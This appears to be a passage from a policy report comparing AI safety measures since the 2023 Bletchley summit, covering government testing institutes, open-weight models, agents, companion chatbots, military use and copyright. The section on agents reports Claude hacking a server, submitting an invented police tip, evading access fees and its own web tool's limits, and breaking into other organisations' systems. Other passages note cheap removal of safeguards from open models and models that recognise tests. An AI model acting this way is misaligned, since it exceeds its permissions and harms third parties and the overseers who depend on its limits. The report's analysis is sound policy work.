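The declaration names two main dangers from frontier AI: deliberate misuse and loss of control over systems that don't do what people intend. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

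The Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI includes narrow AI with harmful abilities as well as general-purpose models, so it might cover the drug-discovery tool that fell outside both the White House promises and the American compute threshold.

The Bletchley declaration gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and other measures. It encourages everyone involved to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous abilities. It sets no deadlines, and the companies were not parties to it. Its main achievement was probably getting the American and Chinese governments to endorse the same description of the danger.

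The second text, on testing, came from a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, together with nine companies if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. Among the companies were Mistral and xAI, neither of which had made promises to the White House. According to UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments planned to:

- build their own capacity for testing, depending on their circumstances
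- see that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release
- share the results, where this is safe, with other countries in which people will use the model
- work towards common methods and, eventually, common standards.

The companies accepted responsibility for testing their models, but the statement does not commit them to hand a model over to a government. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports a stronger promise. It says the companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models, and those present agreed to let the new British institute test models before release. A week later, ministers told Parliament there was a "joint agreement" on testing before and after release, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

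Even this version doesn't specify how early the testers would get a model, how much of it they could examine or what would happen if they found something alarming. If government testers found that a model could guide a biology student through making a pathogen, they could warn the developer, but the developer could release the model anyway.

Several participants thought that the voluntary promises would eventually need legal force. Others suggested that governments should start testing early in a model's training, or that in some circumstances they should presume a model dangerous until its developer has shown that it is safe. This last idea is similar to what Nate Soares wanted from the policies the companies had published the week before. The participants left all these proposals for later summits in South Korea and France.

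### The British institute and its access to models

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, aiming to be ready to test the models due out in 2024. Its functions were to evaluate advanced AI, carry out research and help countries and companies exchange information, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and is a directorate of the government's science department.

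Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has typically tested leading models before their public release, and that those tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. But they point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Recent models also often treat their situation as a likely test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

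In September 2026 the institute temporarily lost some of its access. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British testers until American agencies had finished with them. Kelly (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

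The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

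The interruption lasted only 17 days, but the three models were already on sale, so the institute had apparently missed its chance to test them before the public could use them. It is less clear that anyone broke the Bletchley agreement, because the testing statement gave each government the leading role for models developed in its own country, and nearly all the companies that signed it are American. Under the arrangement Britain had agreed to, its early access depended on the US government as well as on the companies.

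In other work that needed no special access, the institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap suggests how soon after a closed model's release people can get a similar ability without a company's filters.

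The institute also develops Inspect, free testing software that several other national institutes use. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. In October 2026 it announced that it would help developers work out better technical practices, because AI had advanced faster than several of the methods for managing its risks. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

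### The American institute under its third name

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the summit, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government then switched to the term "super intelligence", a change Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and the center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

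The centre's purpose has changed along with its name. In March 2026 its parent standards agency, NIST (2026), listed five priorities for it: spreading American AI at home, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Safety testing can serve some of these aims, but the list leaves out the catastrophic risks that had led the governments at Bletchley to propose testing.

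CAISSI still tests models. It is meant to be the industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has also worked with the British institute, and in April 2026 it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Outsiders now have less chance to see what the centre finds. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. NIST is, however, taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system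 improves a person's ability to do something. But a guide to testing does not replace the test results, which the governments at Bletchley had planned to share with one another where they safely could.

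## Which harms and uses did the measures leave out?

The table compares seven of the main measures as first adopted. A duty is a legal obligation on companies. A promise is something companies committed to do, or a request to them in a voluntary code. A mention means the measure names the harm, or something close to it, but doesn't specify what companies should do about it.

| Harm or use | White House promises, July 2023 | US order | China's Interim Measures | EU AI Act | G7 code | Bletchley Declaration | Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies |
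|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattack | Promise | Duty | Absent | Duty | Promise | Mention | Promise |
| Loss of control | Promise | Duty | Absent | Duty | Promise | Mention | Promise |
| Sexual images | Mention | Mention | Duty | Mention | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deception and elections | Promise | Mention | Duty | Duty | Promise | Mention | Promise |
| Bias | Promise | Mention | Duty | Duty | Promise | Mention | Absent |
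| Privacy | Mention | Mention | Duty | Mention | Promise | Mention | Absent |
| Copyright | Absent | Mention | Duty | Duty | Promise | Absent | Absent |
| Self-harm and emotional dependence | Absent | Absent | Duty | Mention | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of jobs | Mention | Mention | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Military use | Absent | Mention | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

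Some entries in the table overstate what the measures covered. The White House promise on loss of control covered only tests of whether a model can copy itself, and OpenAI's policy dealt with persuasion but Anthropic's did not. Sexual images look neglected partly because Britain, Australia and India dealt with them separately. Open-weight models and agents are two large gaps that don't appear in the table because they are kinds of model rather than kinds of harm.

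### Models that anyone can download

Most of the measures assumed that a company ran the model, which is no longer true once it publishes the weights. The July promises let each company decide whether to publish. Ee and O'Brien note that there were commercial reasons for and against publishing, as well as arguments about safety.

The Bletchley summit didn't settle how to handle open models. According to the UK government's summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), one group there warned that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, but asked only for an open discussion of the risks and benefits. President Biden's order commissioned a study from the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. The NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the models then available.

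Besides leaving out filters, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a firm that adapts a model for customer service may unknowingly weaken its safeguards.

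Mistakes in open-weight models are also hard to undo. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. It could publish a corrected version, but only users who chose to install it would benefit.

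Removing dangerous material before training is the safeguard most likely to keep working after people download a model, because the model has less to recover when somebody fine-tunes it. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering, but it failed in one test on gpt-oss. It may not help much against hacking, because people who defend software need much the same knowledge as those who attack it.

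There is also a good case for openness. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published just before the Bletchley summit and signed by 1,821 people, accepts that people can abuse open models but argues that they can abuse proprietary ones too, that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Signatories from Meta and Mistral had a commercial interest in this argument, but many of the others were independent researchers and campaigners.

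Scrutiny of open models has brought some benefits. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model, for example, let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the frontier. But attackers can study open models too, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may reveal weaknesses that similar closed models share. Finding a flaw also doesn't remove it from the copies people already have.

By 2026 many of the best open-weight models were Chinese. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that American companies were increasingly adopting them because they were cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems. Airbnb uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and thinks replacing one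 model could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending is a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

Airbnb runs its versions on American servers, and the committees accept that this makes user data much less likely to go straight to China. They worry more about dependence, hidden behaviour and hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer presumably competes with Zhipu, but NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. The committees estimate that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

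Their recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and developing an American alternative, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These steps might well reduce dependence on China, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading Zhipu's model, and an equally capable American open-weight model would create much the same problem.

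### Agents that act on websites and files

Most measures concentrated on content rather than on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, websites and files. The companies had promised to test what models could do with tools, but the filters and watermarks of autumn 2023 worked on words, pictures and sound. The limits of AI systems at the time probably explain this focus. According to the UK government, the group that discussed loss of control at Bletchley noted that these systems needed human prompting, generally failed at long plans and could do little in the real world.

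An agent can do harm without producing anything that such a filter would block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal use:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or a fee that restricted access to data
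- using link shorteners to get past the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Claude entered an invented tip in a Philadelphia police tip form. The same words would be harmless in a short story. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell that the form is real or that Claude had no permission to submit it.

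Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour. Rijo points out that the company didn't say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often Claude does this.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the cases. It later scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious. This suggests that such break-ins are rare, although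 Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the scan.

Companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 to monitor their models, but false police tips are a much less obvious target for monitoring than hacked servers.

### Companion chatbots

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, got a similar result in 11 countries (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). Most of the young people with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

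It is less clear how much harm this does. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a strong friendship in person.

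The filters of 2023 mostly judged one prompt or answer at a time. They could catch a message that encouraged suicide, which Llama Guard had a category for. Emotional dependence is harder to catch because it can develop over months of conversation in which every message is harmless. The risk was still foreseeable, since Inflection already offered a long-term companion. Article 10 of China's Interim Measures required providers to prevent minors from relying too much on generative AI or becoming addicted to it. The EU's AI Act bans some systems that manipulate people or exploit their age, which might cover a few companions, but it doesn't mention emotional dependence.

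American states have since passed laws on AI companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The crisis referrals seem useful, but a reminder that the companion is software may not help much if the user already knows that and prefers the companion to their relatives.

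### Military use

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Biden's order left military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which he issued in October 2024. The White House promises, the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration set no rules for armed forces. Companies could change their own policies. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it dropped that phrase from its usage rules but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons.

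The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI system from the American company Palantir, helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

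Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If old intelligence was the main cause, improving the model's behavior might not have saved anyone. A filter against bomb recipes wouldn't have helped either, since an army choosing targets already has weapons. A rule about how recent the intelligence must be, or how long a person must spend checking each target, might have helped more, but none of the measures in the table includes such a rule.

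### Copyright

In autumn 2023, several companies offered to cover the legal costs of business customers accused of infringing copyright with AI output. Microsoft announced its offer in September, Google in October, and OpenAI and Amazon in November.

AI companies' offers to cover customers against copyright claims eased the customers' fear of being sued, which made the products easier to sell, but gave artists no new rights. Suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator, and an illustrator sues the agency because the result closely resembles one of her pictures. The AI company would defend the agency and pay any damages, typically on condition that the agency had left the product's filters on and hadn't tried to copy anyone. The illustrator would face a richer opponent. She isn't a party to the contract, so she can't use it to make the company pay for training on her work, remove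 her work from the training data or tell her whether it was there.

The White House promises didn't address whether companies could train on copyrighted work without permission, perhaps because American courts were already considering the question. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled, in a suit brought by authors against Anthropic, that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the suit, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment was for the pirated copies, so it didn't establish that companies must pay authors for training.

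### Present harms or extreme risks?

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included the American and British trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes their complaint that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, while the companies building the systems sought to shape the rules. They wanted action on existing harms, such as job losses caused by an algorithm's decision, unfair profiling for loans, discredited predictive policing and pressure on artists. They also wanted the people affected to have an equal say.

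Verdict reported that the organisers had blamed the small venue for the limit of 100 guests, but that doesn't explain how the guests were chosen. The summit's subject was also narrow. The government's background report discussed bias and jobs but excluded systems such as DALL·E 3 from the summit's scope, according to Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. A fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs made with DALL·E 3 would therefore have been off the agenda. Sunak had said on 26 October, before the letter came out, that the focus on extreme risks was vital but that the same discussions should address immediate harms. One roundtable did cover crime, elections and inequality.

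The case for putting extreme risks first is compatible with taking present harms seriously. The group at Bletchley that discussed loss of control agreed that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. Nobody could repair a catastrophe on that scale, so the safeguards would have to be ready before anyone knew whether they were necessary. Another group thought that governments should make better use of existing tools against present harms, including privacy and liability laws. Governments had far less experience of testing whether a chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen.

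But existing laws only help if somebody enforces them. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped coordinate the letter, said that British public bodies were also using AI in ways that exposed people to error and bias. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute later similarly criticised Anthropic for worrying too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary chatbot errors, from its first safety policy onwards. Nate Soares had criticised the same policy as far too weak against catastrophe.

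The letter was a fair criticism of the summit, but less so of that autumn's other measures. Most of its examples involve software that sorts people rather than generative models, and both Biden's order and the EU's AI Act dealt with such software at length. Governments can in principle regulate both, since testing a model for weapons risks doesn't prevent anyone from testing a recruitment tool for bias. The EU, however, has postponed its rules for recruitment tools but not those for the most powerful models.
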